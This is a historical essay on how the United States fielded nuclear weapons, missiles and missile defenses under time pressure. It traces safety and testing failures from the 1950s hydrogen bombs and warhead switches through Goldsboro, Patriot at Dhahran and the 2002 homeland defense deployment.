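On October 29, 1953, the National Security Council (1953) adopted NSC 162/2, the policy paper behind Eisenhower's New Look. It called for a military able to inflict "massive retaliatory damage by offensive striking power" (reprinted by Alpha History, a teaching website). In a war, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Smith (1953) told Eisenhower in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* that the State and Defense departments disagreed about what that sentence meant.

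Economic concerns were part of the policy from the start. According to the State Department record of the Council's discussion, Eisenhower's adviser Robert Cutler said the draft emphasized the threat to the American economy from within, as well as retaliation and the "normalization of atomic weapons". Because Eisenhower was substituting nuclear weapons for divisions, every month of testing created a military disadvantage that a country with a large army in reserve would not have faced.

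Yet the paper judged a deliberate Soviet attack on the United States improbable through mid-1955, partly because the United States could retaliate. Officials who hurried weapons into service in 1954 were guarding against an attack that their own government considered unlikely.

### Hydrogen bombs for an emergency

The first hydrogen bombs that American aircraft could carry came from an "emergency capability" program, which supplied early versions for use if war broke out before the regular ones were ready. The Nuclear Weapon Archive (2023), a reference website, lists five Mark 14 bombs that entered the stockpile starting in February 1954. Scientists first exploded the design on April 26, in the Castle Union test, and it yielded 6.9 megatons, roughly twice the prediction. For about two months, the United States held hydrogen bombs of a design that nobody had tested at full scale. A crew that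 dropped one would have had to escape a much larger explosion than the designers expected.

These bombs had few safety features. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) helps explain why. S2C stands for safety, security and control, and Sandia designed the weapons' electrical systems. In the early 1950s crews kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of a weapon until they prepared for a strike, so engineers thought of nuclear safety as a wartime matter. Two agreements in January 1953 divided responsibility for nuclear weapons between the military and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built them, but neither agreement mentioned safety.

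The Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, yielded 15 megatons, when the device's designers had expected about 6. Most of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-7, which the designers had assumed would stay nearly inert. Instead, fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fused and released far more energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The commanders had learned a few hours before the test that the winds were becoming less favorable, but they went ahead.

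Tests are meant to find such errors, so Bravo is not an example of a state fielding an unproven weapon. But it shows how wrong excellent physicists could be about a calculation they trusted, which makes relying on the untested Mark 14 for two months look worse. It also fits the idea that states take less care when others bear the harm, since the people who suffered most had no say in the test.

### Atlas and its warhead

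In 1955 Eisenhower made intercontinental missiles the highest national priority, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear History*. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force program, relied on concurrency, which meant that his organization built launch sites, trained crews and set up production while engineers were still learning to make the Atlas missile fly. It also hired second contractors for major components and began developing another missile, Titan, in case Atlas failed.

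The first two Atlas flights, in June and September 1957, both failed. The missile first flew its full range in November 1958, and less than a year later the Air Force had three on alert at a base in California. It later built 72 underground silos for the last model. In 1963 and 1964, explosions wrecked four of the silos during exercises in which crews loaded the missile's liquid oxygen and fuel. The Air Force retired the last Atlas in 1965, less than six years after the first went on alert.

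Concurrency gave the United States a few unreliable Atlas missiles early, and engineers used further launches to improve the design. By February 1962 it was good enough to put John Glenn into orbit. The country also had bombers, so it did not depend on Atlas alone. Concurrency can be defended here on much the same grounds as for CORONA, but only for the missile, because flights could reveal little about whether a warhead was safe to store and handle.

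Test explosions in 1957 revealed a safety problem in the first Atlas warhead, and by early 1958 the program had canceled the design. Stevens was the project engineer for the electrical system of its replacement, the W49. His group had to develop it in seven months, during the alarm over Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. The engineers removed a safety switch because they thought the warhead was harmless until the missile sent it two separate electrical signals after launch.

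In January 1958 Air Force safety reviewers disagreed, warning that anyone who knew the circuits and had some equipment, a little time and the intent could set off a full-scale explosion. They proposed relying on guards, but Stevens's supervisor, Bob Peurifoy, instead added a switch that stayed open until it sensed the missile accelerating. The Army objected that a switch triggered by re-entry might interfere with the fuze of its Jupiter missile, so the engineers turned the switch around to sense the launch. The kits were due by August 1959. By then, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *History Of Mk49 Warhead*, early W49s had been in the stockpile for nearly a year.

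### One-point safety

Peurifoy's switch guarded against an electrical signal at the wrong time. A fire or crash could also set off a warhead's chemical explosive directly. This became much more dangerous from 1957, when new weapons had sealed pits, with the plutonium or uranium permanently inside the explosive. Crews no longer had to insert a core or charge a battery that lasted less than a month, so bombers could stand on alert with complete weapons. But every weapon now contained everything it needed for a nuclear explosion. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the chance of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

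A normal nuclear explosion requires the chemical explosive to detonate at several points almost simultaneously, so that it squeezes the core evenly. An accident is more likely to set it off at one point. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation produces no significant nuclear yield. The government's standard, given in *Report to Congress* (Kidder, 1991), is that after a detonation at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be less than one in a million. The government adopted this standard in 1968, when sealed weapons had already been in service for about a decade.

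*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) reports that of 29 tests the Los Alamos laboratory conducted on the new designs from 1955 to 1957, more than a third were safety tests. The United States suspended nuclear testing on October 31, 1958, and its designers used the pause to study puzzling results. In June 1959, two of them reported that a weapon's safety seemed to depend critically on which point detonated first. Some weapons that had passed safety tests might have failed if the detonation had started at a different point.

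This cast doubt on four weapons that had become operational in 1958. Miller, Brown and Alonso write in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (1987) that the military suspended bomber missions in Europe at a time of high tension, and that the B28 bomb was "in effect" grounded. The military gave up readiness because of a possible accident, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a race makes officials indifferent to such risks.

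The moratorium ruled out addressing the problem with more nuclear tests, so Los Alamos proposed experiments small enough to fall outside it. The scientists would put so little uranium or plutonium in a weapon that a nuclear reaction was impossible, and detonate its chemical explosive at one point. They would then repeat the experiment with slightly more of the material each time until they detected neutrons multiplying. That would let them estimate how a complete weapon would behave while stopping well short of a nuclear explosion.

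Eisenhower approved the plan in secret, with each experiment limited to the energy of one pound of explosive. Los Alamos set off the first on January 12, 1960, at a remote site on its own land, and had answered the most urgent questions by April 1. It carried out 35 experiments in all, the early ones 50 to 100 feet underground. The largest released the energy of 0.4 pounds of explosive. Hardly anyone outside the laboratory noticed the program until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, mentioned it in a 1976 memoir.

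The results led to a safer version of one weapon. Scientists happened to have tested that version at full yield before the moratorium. When a bomber crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the explosive in one of these modified bombs went off and scattered plutonium but produced no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that without the change a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely. Another weapon failed the experiments, and nobody had tested a safe version at full yield, so a fix had to wait until nuclear testing resumed in 1961.

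Thorn and Westervelt worked at Los Alamos, and Miller and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory, when Congress was considering tighter limits on testing, so both groups had reason to emphasize the drawbacks of a moratorium. But the moratorium, which was meant to slow the arms race, did make weapons already in service harder to verify.

### The Polaris warhead

Livermore designed the W47 warhead for Polaris, the first American ballistic missile launched from submarines. The designers could not make the warhead one-point safe before the moratorium on nuclear testing began, and they could not run the tests they needed to redesign it during the moratorium. They therefore added a mechanical device to prevent a nuclear explosion until the warhead armed itself. The first Polaris submarine, the USS *George Washington*, began its first patrol in November 1960.

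Inspectors later sampled warheads from the stockpile and found that in many of them the device did not fully release. Miller and colleagues write that "a large fraction" would have been duds and that the number was growing with age, which they attribute to corrosion. Stevens describes what seems to be the same failure and adds that a physicist had designed the mechanism in a hurry. Engineers had tested it in ordinary air, but there was no oxygen inside the sealed warhead, and the mechanism's sliding metal surfaces became too stiff for the spring-driven motor. The Navy finally had to install a one-point-safe design in place of the part of the warhead that had made the device necessary.

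In May 1962 a submarine launched a Polaris with a live warhead, which exploded as planned over the Pacific. But if half the warheads had been duds, a single test would still have had an even chance of success. The fault left Polaris much weaker than American commanders believed, though the missile could still deter Soviet leaders who did not know about the fault. Unlike the other cases, this one involved too much caution in one respect, since a safety device disabled the weapon. The mistake was to rely on it without testing it under the conditions of long-term service.

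Other weapons had similar problems. The W45, which entered service in 1962, gave half its expected yield when scientists tested it under aged conditions. Miller and colleagues count seven new designs that entered the stockpile during the moratorium, and find that a third of all designs fielded after 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve a problem. Critics said the laboratories had fielded weapons without testing them thoroughly. Miller and colleagues reply that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested", since designers usually explode fewer than ten weapons of each design over its lifetime. Even ten flawless tests would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 26 percent. Any further assurance came from the designers' judgment, so a fault they had not imagined could remain in the stockpile for years.

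### Goldsboro

Around midnight on January 23–24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two hydrogen bombs separated from the aircraft as it broke up. One came down by parachute with little damage, and the other fell freely and broke apart in a field. Three of the eight crew members died. The Air Force dug 50 feet down without recovering all the uranium, then bought the right to control digging at the site. In a 1969 memorandum released in 2013, Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, concluded that only a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

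The bombs depended on that switch partly because of an argument in the mid-1950s. Don Cotter, an engineer at Sandia, wanted both a low-voltage and a high-voltage arming switch. His colleague Lee Hollingsworth, who led the project that produced the type of bomb lost at Goldsboro, thought the low-voltage switch was enough. Neither could overrule the other, so each built what he preferred. At about the same time, a vice president of the laboratory told engineers working on a faulty safety switch that he would accept some loss of safety to keep to the schedule. Few documents from the period record that trade-off so plainly, though the engineers fixed the fault in time.

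Sandia had already designed a modification that, according to Stevens, would have made the bombs respond better to the accident. The modification grew out of a 1957 review by a board of officers under Captain William Klee. Some at the laboratory accused the board of "nit-picking" and "incredible what-iffing", but Sandia accepted its criticisms and spent a year answering them. Nearly four years after the review, the Air Force had not modified these bombs. After the accident, it took all bombs of this type off alert until it had modified them. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking that such changes reached the weapons promptly.

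A loose nut caused another scare in 1962. After four bombs came off alert at an overseas base, crews found the bombs' safety switches in the armed position. Paul Souder, a Sandia engineer, spent seven months tracing the cause to an aircraft junction box, where the nut had connected a disused radar-heating circuit to an arming line. The Pentagon did not classify the event as an accident. The fault illustrates the kind of failure that Danzig, in his report for CNAS, expects from complex systems, because no bomb designer would have thought to study the radar heater.

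### Locks and stronger safety designs

A safety switch is supposed to stay open in an accident, while a lock is supposed to prevent unauthorized use. Fred Iklé of RAND suggested a lock inside the warhead in 1958. Late in 1960 Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, toured bases in Europe with members of Congress worried about who really controlled American weapons there. He realized that a coded switch Sandia was developing for safety could serve as a lock. On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks, called "permissive action links," for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Many officers resented them as a civilian intrusion, and their early batteries were unreliable.

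Accidents required a different solution, because nobody could detonate a few million warheads to prove that the risk was below one in a million. In 1972 Sandia developed a design that made the problem manageable. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, explain that it surrounds the critical electrical parts with a barrier, and that power can enter only through two "strong links". One link needs a coded input from the operator, and the other needs the motion of a proper flight. Tests and analysis show that each fails less than once in a thousand accidents. If the links fail independently, the chance that both fail is below

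1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

By the calculation used earlier for fuzes, testing alone would take about 3,000 flawless trials for each strong link, compared with 3 million for the complete weapon. An intense fire might destroy both strong links at once, so the design also includes "weak links", which are essential to a detonation but fail at lower temperatures than the strong links. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, describes how later designers used such passive features to claim safety levels of one in a million or even one in a billion without nuclear tests. Drell and colleagues caution that nobody can confirm such figures for every possible accident.

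The safer design entered service in 1977, but by 1990 only about half of American nuclear weapons had it. The warhead of the SRAM-A, a missile that bombers carried on alert, was among those without it. Engineers had warned since 1974 that an aircraft fire might scatter the warhead's plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. The Pentagon took the missile off the alert bombers in June 1990, after the concern became public. A rush to field the weapon might explain its original design, but it hardly explains why the Pentagon took 16 years to respond to the warnings.

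The Navy made a more deliberate choice in 1983. For the W88 warhead of its new Trident missile, it could have used an explosive that was much harder to set off by accident. But this explosive is heavier and bulkier for the same energy, so using it would have meant a modest loss of yield, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. The Navy kept the older explosive. Its officials thought the safety benefit was very small for missiles kept in submarines, away from towns. Drell and colleagues, with newer calculations, were less sure, because the warheads sit around a rocket motor that might detonate while crews are loading the missile.

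### Rickover's reactors

The missiles on the USS *George Washington* carried the faulty W47 warheads, but the submarine's reactor had a much better record. Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, directed the Navy's reactor program from 1949 to 1982. He also held a post at the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could press for a reactor as a naval officer and approve it as a civilian official.

Rickover was in a hurry too. Shipbuilders began the first nuclear submarine, the USS *Nautilus*, in June 1952, before any reactor of its type had run. But he had insisted on building a complete prototype in the Idaho desert, inside a section of submarine hull. It started up in March 1953, and that summer it ran at high power for long enough to have driven a submarine across the Atlantic. In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst while the *Nautilus* was in dock. Inspectors found that it was the wrong kind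 of pipe and could not tell where else the builders had installed it. Rickover had all the suspect piping replaced, although this delayed the ship. The *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955.

The Navy says its reactors have never had an accident that harmed people or the environment, though the claim rests mainly on its own records. The loss of the submarine USS *Thresher* in 1963, with 129 men aboard, complicates that claim. Investigators thought a seawater pipe had probably burst and the reactor had shut down automatically, leaving the boat without enough power to reach the surface. The shutdown protected the reactor but may have endangered the crew. Rickover's organization later shortened the procedure for restarting a reactor at sea.

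A reactor runs for thousands of hours in peacetime, so its faults show up, whereas a warhead sits unused. The Navy also had a selfish reason to be careful with reactors, because a serious leak would have killed American sailors and might have closed ports to nuclear ships. This supports the view that armed forces test well for failures they will notice themselves. The comparison is not entirely fair to Livermore, though, because the *George Washington*'s reactor was of a type already at sea, while the warhead was new.

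Authority also mattered. Rickover oversaw design, manufacture and training for three decades, and he interviewed the officers who would run the reactors. Authority over weapon safety was divided. When Sandia designed a better control box to prevent crews from arming bombs by mistake, the armed services at first refused to pay for it. Carl Carlson, who had written the laboratories' first joint safety report, resigned in frustration over his dealings with Livermore. Rickover's success complicates the usual advice that weapons need an evaluator independent of the builder, because he largely filled both roles. His standards survived because he cared about them and had the power to stop work, so a government that copied this arrangement would have a fragile safeguard.

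### Advantage, fear, money and rivalry

Fear and ambition are hardest to separate at the start of the hydrogen bomb program. On October 5, 1949, less than two weeks after President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, frightened by the loss of the American monopoly, urged his colleagues to make a "quantum jump". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wanted an intensive effort "to get ahead" with the hydrogen bomb. The United States was already far ahead, having begun that year with 56 atomic bombs, and Strauss wanted to widen the lead.

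Fear explains much of the haste that followed. The W49 schedule came from the alarm over Sputnik, and the sealed weapons on alert were meant to survive a surprise attack. Officials might have demanded both even if they had wanted only parity. Eisenhower's offset strategy, which relied on nuclear weapons in place of troops, added to the pressure to field weapons early, whether or not anyone expected a decisive advantage from a particular bomb.

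Money and divided responsibility better explain why known faults, such as those in the control box and the SRAM-A, lasted so long. Rivalry among the services also added work and argument. The Army and Air Force built Jupiter and Thor, two missiles for nearly the same task, and then disagreed with Sandia about the safety of the warhead both missiles carried. The National Security Archive, in its introduction to Stevens's history, also stresses the conflicting priorities of the civilian and military organizations. A government that did not seek superiority could have had all these problems.

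The W88 is the best evidence that military advantage itself could outweigh safety, because the Navy knew its alternatives and gave up the safer one for performance. But the gain in range or number of warheads was modest, and officials believed the added risk was tiny. The pursuit of advantage had a larger effect on the size of the arsenals. The National Security Archive attributes the more than 70,000 warheads that the United States and the Soviet Union produced to their seeking the ability to strike first, while China and France built small forces for deterrence. If each warhead is equally safe, a country with a hundred times as many should expect roughly a hundred times as many accidents. A state pursuing superiority can therefore run far more risk without lowering its safety standard for any one weapon.

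When a test or calculation revealed a specific danger, American officials often acted on it despite the rivalry. They canceled the first Atlas warhead, grounded the B28 and approved the secret experiments. They were much more willing to accept a danger that nobody had yet demonstrated, as with the Mark 14, the W47's safety device and the weapons that had passed one-point tests too easily. None of the motives above explains this pattern by itself. The pattern makes the decision about how much to test especially important, because a state that skips a test loses the finding that might have persuaded it to stop.

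## Precision weapons and missile defense: when testing rules tightened and when they were waived

In the 1980s the rules for testing American weapons became much stricter, even though the Pentagon was again seeking a decisive lead over the Soviet Union. Congress forced most of the change. Its rules worked fairly well for guns and armored vehicles, but they had little effect on missile defense, which promised the largest advantage and was the hardest system to test.

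### What Assault Breaker demonstrated

In 1978 William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, told Congress that he wanted American forces to see every high-value target on the battlefield, hit any target they could see, and destroy any target they could hit. Assault Breaker, which began that year, was an attempt to show that technologies the armed services were already developing could do this together. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) gives a detailed history. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned the study from the Institute for Defense Analyses.

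Once the airborne radar had found a column of tanks, a ground center would combine its data with other intelligence and order a launch. The radar would then correct the missile's course in flight. The missile released more than one type of munition. One type glided while scanning for the heat of a tank's engine, then flew into the tank. Another, called Skeet, fired a metal slug at the tank from about 100 meters away.

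DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, approved the program although he thought the concept "fragile", because it linked many parts that nobody had proved in combat. The engineers tested components first and then combined them. In 1980, DARPA abandoned one munition design, which used short-wavelength radar to find tanks, after it failed its drop tests. The final shots were meant to be against moving tanks, with an airborne radar guiding the missile. But in the last trials, in late 1982, the tanks were stationary and the radar was on the ground. After several failures, five heat-seeking munitions hit five tanks, while the Skeet munitions hit none.

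The trials showed that the munitions could find tanks parked in the New Mexico desert, but not that the whole system could find a moving column in European weather while the Soviet army jammed the radar and set out decoys. The munition was also not ready to produce. General Donald Keith, who ran the Army's research, told Congress that nobody had yet made the sensor small enough to fit into a missile along with its warhead.

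| Part of Assault Breaker | What it led to | When it reached the field |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne radar | JSTARS surveillance aircraft | Two development aircraft flew in the 1991 Gulf War; the Pentagon approved full production in 1996 |
| Missile | ATACMS | 1990, with munitions for softer targets than tanks |
| Heat-seeking munition | BAT, which also listened for tanks | Small numbers from 2002; the Army canceled further work in 2003 |
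| Skeet | An Air Force cluster weapon dropped from aircraft | Almost 15 years after the trials |

This delay had more to do with service interests and budgets than with caution. The Army would have had to depend on the Air Force to find its targets, and the missiles competed for money with tanks and fighter aircraft that the services wanted more. DARPA's *Assault Breaker*, a page in the agency's own history, credits the program with weapons that were "ultimately fielded with high success", but Van Atta and colleagues conclude that the move from demonstration to a working set of weapons "largely failed". Both judgments are defensible, since several parts proved useful but nobody fielded the integrated system. American forces could not attack moving tanks at long range until after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved.

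If Robert Work is right that the 1982 demonstration helped change minds on the Soviet General Staff, the United States gained some deterrence from five hits on parked tanks, years before it had a usable weapon. Rivals often can't tell what a demonstration left out, so a state that mainly wants to deter them can benefit from showing a technology early without sending an unproven version to its troops. This becomes dangerous if the state's own leaders also believe the technology is ready.

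### Congress insists on realistic tests

Until 1983 the officials who oversaw operational testing worked for the under secretary in charge of developing weapons. Members of Congress from both parties suspected that this arrangement led officials to play down bad results. In September 1983 Congress created an operational test office over the Pentagon's objections, led by a director whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. A major weapon could not go beyond low-rate production until the director had reported on whether its tests were adequate and whether it would work in combat. The post stayed empty until April 1985, when Jack Krings, a former test pilot, took it.

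Krings soon had to judge the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis that was supposed to protect armored columns from helicopters and jets. The Army had tried to save time by combining an existing hull, existing guns and a radar adapted from a fighter, and it had ordered production before operational testing was complete. After soldiers operated the guns in realistic trials in 1985, Krings concluded that the Sergeant York did not adequately protect the force and was out of service too often. Soviet helicopters had also acquired missiles that outranged it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the gun that August, before any unit had to take it to war. The Pentagon had already spent about $1.8 billion, a good deal of it wasted because the Army had ordered production so early.

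The dispute over the Bradley, an armored vehicle that carries infantry, concerned the safety of American soldiers more directly. James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the defense secretary's office, wanted to fire Soviet antitank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in battle. The Army preferred to start with separate components and partly loaded vehicles, and in some tests it filled the fuel tanks with water. Its engineers reasonably argued that it is hard to tell which part failed first after a vehicle has burned to the ground. But their approach also delayed finding out how many soldiers would die when a missile hit a fully loaded Bradley.

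In 1984 the Pentagon moved to transfer Burton to Alaska, then backed down after members of Congress protested. In 1986 it made him choose between another transfer and retirement, and he retired. His career is some evidence that people who object can lose their standing, although he was opposing the Bradley, an ordinary armored vehicle that nobody expected to decide the Cold War. He also won much of the argument. Later that year Congress passed the live-fire testing law, which requires the Pentagon to fire realistic munitions at combat-loaded vehicles and aircraft of types that carry crews before full production. The defense secretary can waive the full test by certifying that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The Army added armor and fragment-catching liners to later Bradleys and stored some of the ammunition differently.

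Congress imposed these rules during the largest American peacetime military buildup since the early Cold War. A state can therefore seek superiority while raising its testing standards, if a body outside the military insists on it and can withhold money. The Bradley case also suggests that self-interest may not be enough to produce good tests, since the Army resisted a test meant to protect its own soldiers.

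However, Congress worried mainly about wasted money and American casualties, so its testing rules offered little protection to bystanders. The rules also applied most firmly to weapons that officials did not regard as decisive. The stealth aircraft of the same period, by contrast, went through a secret program with its own schedule.

The operational test office also had no veto. The Air Force had scheduled an operational test of JSTARS, the radar aircraft that grew out of Assault Breaker, for November 1995, but changed the plan because it needed the aircraft over Bosnia. The office based its evaluation partly on that deployment. It found that the aircraft struggled to reach 36,000 feet, well below the required 42,000, and that with a heavy fuel load they needed about 11,000 feet of runway, compared with the NATO standard of 8,000. They also missed their reliability targets. The Pentagon still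 approved full production in September 1996.

That decision had some justification, because commanders had found the radar valuable in two conflicts, and the faults limited where and how long the aircraft could fly. Congress did not always push for caution. After the Gulf War, it wanted to buy JSTARS aircraft sooner, but the Air Force resisted because it thought the war had exposed problems that needed more testing.

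### Parnas's case against untestable software

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied a network of sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. If it worked, it would protect American cities and give the United States a decisive advantage, because the Soviet Union could no longer retaliate. The system's computers would have to detect the launches, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether each shot had succeeded.

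The program's office asked nine scientists to advise it on computing for $1,000 a day, including David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). Parnas resigned on June 28, 1985. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not oppose weapons research. He objected that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the program, as he explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

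He began with the difference between software and most other machines. In a machine that obeys continuous physical laws, such as a fuze, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so testers can infer what happens between the points they tried. They can't do this with software, because one changed digit can send a program down a completely different path, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all.

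Programmers cope with this by trial and error. They release a program when they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy their managers, then fix the rest as users report them. Military software is handled the same way. Parnas described programmers traveling by helicopter to fix software aboard Navy ships, and technicians leaving notes about faults on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam.

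The SDI program could not go through this process, because nobody could stage a Soviet nuclear attack as a rehearsal. Its designers would have to guess the characteristics of Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of an attack. They could not know which sensors, computers and communication links would survive the first minutes. The battle would also be over before anyone could find and correct an error.

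Parnas then considered what might replace realistic testing. Better design methods reduce the number of errors, but engineers apply them well only when they have built similar systems before, and nobody had built anything like SDI. Mathematicians could prove that a program met its specification, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. SDI's specification would also rest on guesses about the enemy, so a program proved to meet it might still fail against a real attack.

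He was equally doubtful about artificial intelligence, which then often meant rules copied from human experts. Programmers added a new rule whenever the program failed, and the result was usually hard to understand or predict. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. Modern AI systems learn from data instead, but the same complaint applies to them.

That December, Parnas told a congressional committee that the software would be vulnerable to catastrophic failure, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. His argument shows that American leaders could not have known whether the program would work, and would have been reckless to give up other protection because of it.

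### The Eastport reply

The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, published its conclusions in December 1985. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) found that the necessary software could be built with technology that might exist within several years. But the panel agreed that no full-scale test was possible short of war and that software of this size would inevitably contain errors. It also judged that the contractors' designs it had seen could not be built successfully, because they required software too complex to test adequately.

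The group proposed changing the design. The United States had never carried out a full-scale test of its nuclear missile force either, but its commanders trusted that force because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. If a type of missile reaches its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners can expect roughly 80 percent to do so in a war. The group wanted a missile defense whose parts would also fail independently. Its satellites would work in small groups that shared information when they could but did not depend on it, so engineers could test a few of them and infer how the whole system would perform. Without close coordination, some weapons would waste shots on the same target, but the group estimated that this would reduce performance by only about 20 percent.

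This independence matters because a shared fault could disable every satellite at once. Suppose that 100 satellites each have an 80 percent chance of working. If their failures are independent, between 70 and 90 will almost always work. If the only risk is instead a software fault with a 20 percent chance of disabling all of them, the average is still 80, but either all the satellites will work or none will. Tests of individual satellites might not distinguish the two cases, because the shared fault might appear only under the conditions of a real attack.

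Loose coordination removes some shared causes of failure, such as an overloaded central computer, but not all of them. Satellites that run the same program share its errors, and a decoy that fools one sensor will probably fool every sensor of the same type. The group recommended redundancy and programs that check one another, which would help, but engineers would still have to demonstrate that failures were independent, and they could not do so completely without a realistic attack.

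The group also wanted extensive simulation, including simulated attacks fed to satellites already in orbit. The SDI office likewise answered Parnas that simulations could provide realistic tests. In 1989 *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that simulations would be realistic because a computer can't tell a simulated attack from a real one. That was true of the computers of the time, though it may not be true of a capable AI system. Even where it is true, it only ensures that the program behaves normally during the simulation. Programmers can simulate only the Soviet tactics they have thought of, which are the ones the program is most likely to handle well.

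The two sides were partly judging different systems. Parnas held the software to Reagan's goal of making missiles obsolete, which required near-perfect performance. The Eastport group did not expect early versions to be near-perfect and thought a defense could be worthwhile if it made Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed. Two members of the group, Cohen and Seitz, complained in *Star Wars Software* that Parnas was responding to his own concerns instead of the group's report, which they said covered only technical and management questions.

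Both sides nevertheless agreed that ordinary development would not produce a trustworthy system, and that the system had to be designed for testing from the start. The United States never built it, so neither prediction was tested in war.

### Patriot and the clock at Dhahran

The Patriot air defense system is a smaller example of Parnas's point about software and experience. The Army developed it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles over Europe, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says it performed very well against such targets in exercises. The Army expected each battery to run for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as the targets it was originally designed for, and kept some batteries running for days.

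GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains the failure on February 25 at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. After Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time to calculate the small region of sky where the missile should appear next, and ignored everything outside that region. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the software converted into seconds.

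The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact value in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, and the error grew to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time. The region the radar searched had shifted by 55 meters after 8 hours and by 137 meters after 20, which was enough for the radar to lose a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its search region had shifted by 687 meters, and it never fired at the incoming missile.

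The Army had been warned two weeks earlier. On February 11, Israeli crews who had attached data recorders to their batteries reported that the shift appeared after 8 hours of continuous operation. Army programmers released corrected software five days later. On February 21, the Patriot project office warned users about "very long run times" but did not specify how long. Restarting the system takes 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on wartime transport.

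Supporters of early fielding can fairly point out that the Army fixed in five days a fault that years of development had missed, and that it changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict. But learning from use requires records, and American commanders had declined to attach recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The poor records also made it hard to know how well Patriot had worked. The project manager claimed that it had succeeded against 70 percent of the Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two of the main documents he cited did not support that figure.

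### The friendly-fire inquiries of 2003

By the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had improved Patriot considerably and had tested it against ballistic missiles. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado that March and a US Navy F-18 in April, killing three airmen.

The British inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile because their flight paths were similar. The rules for recognizing such missiles were very broad and did not reflect what Iraq had. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and lacked good communications with other units. US Central Command concluded that Patriot had also misidentified the F-18 as an Iraqi missile.

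In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system as a whole and found that crews had learned to trust its automation, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were about 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy ballistic missile attacks. If Patriot misidentified even one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, there would be about four false targets, nearly half the number of real attacks. A trial in which most targets are hostile would hardly reveal this problem.

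The board also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly, and had done so in many earlier training exercises. Its members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The tests had revealed the fault before the war, but the Army had no rule requiring somebody to correct it before crews relied on the system around friendly aircraft.

### A homeland defense fielded before its operational tests

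On December 11, 2002, an interceptor for the planned American homeland missile defense missed its target because its kill vehicle, the part meant to collide with an enemy warhead in space, failed to separate from its rocket. Six days later, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would start deploying the system in 2004. It would be far smaller than Reagan's shield, with a few interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. Kill vehicles had hit their targets in five of eight attempts, but those attempts used a substitute rocket, and the system had not yet undergone operational testing.

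The Pentagon could field the interceptors without breaking the operational testing law, which applies when a program moves beyond low-rate production. In January 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had freed the Missile Defense Agency from the usual process for setting a weapon's requirements and from much of the ordinary procurement system. The agency bought the interceptors with research money, called the site a "test bed", and did not declare that the program had moved beyond low-rate production. Soldiers could therefore operate the system while it legally remained in development.

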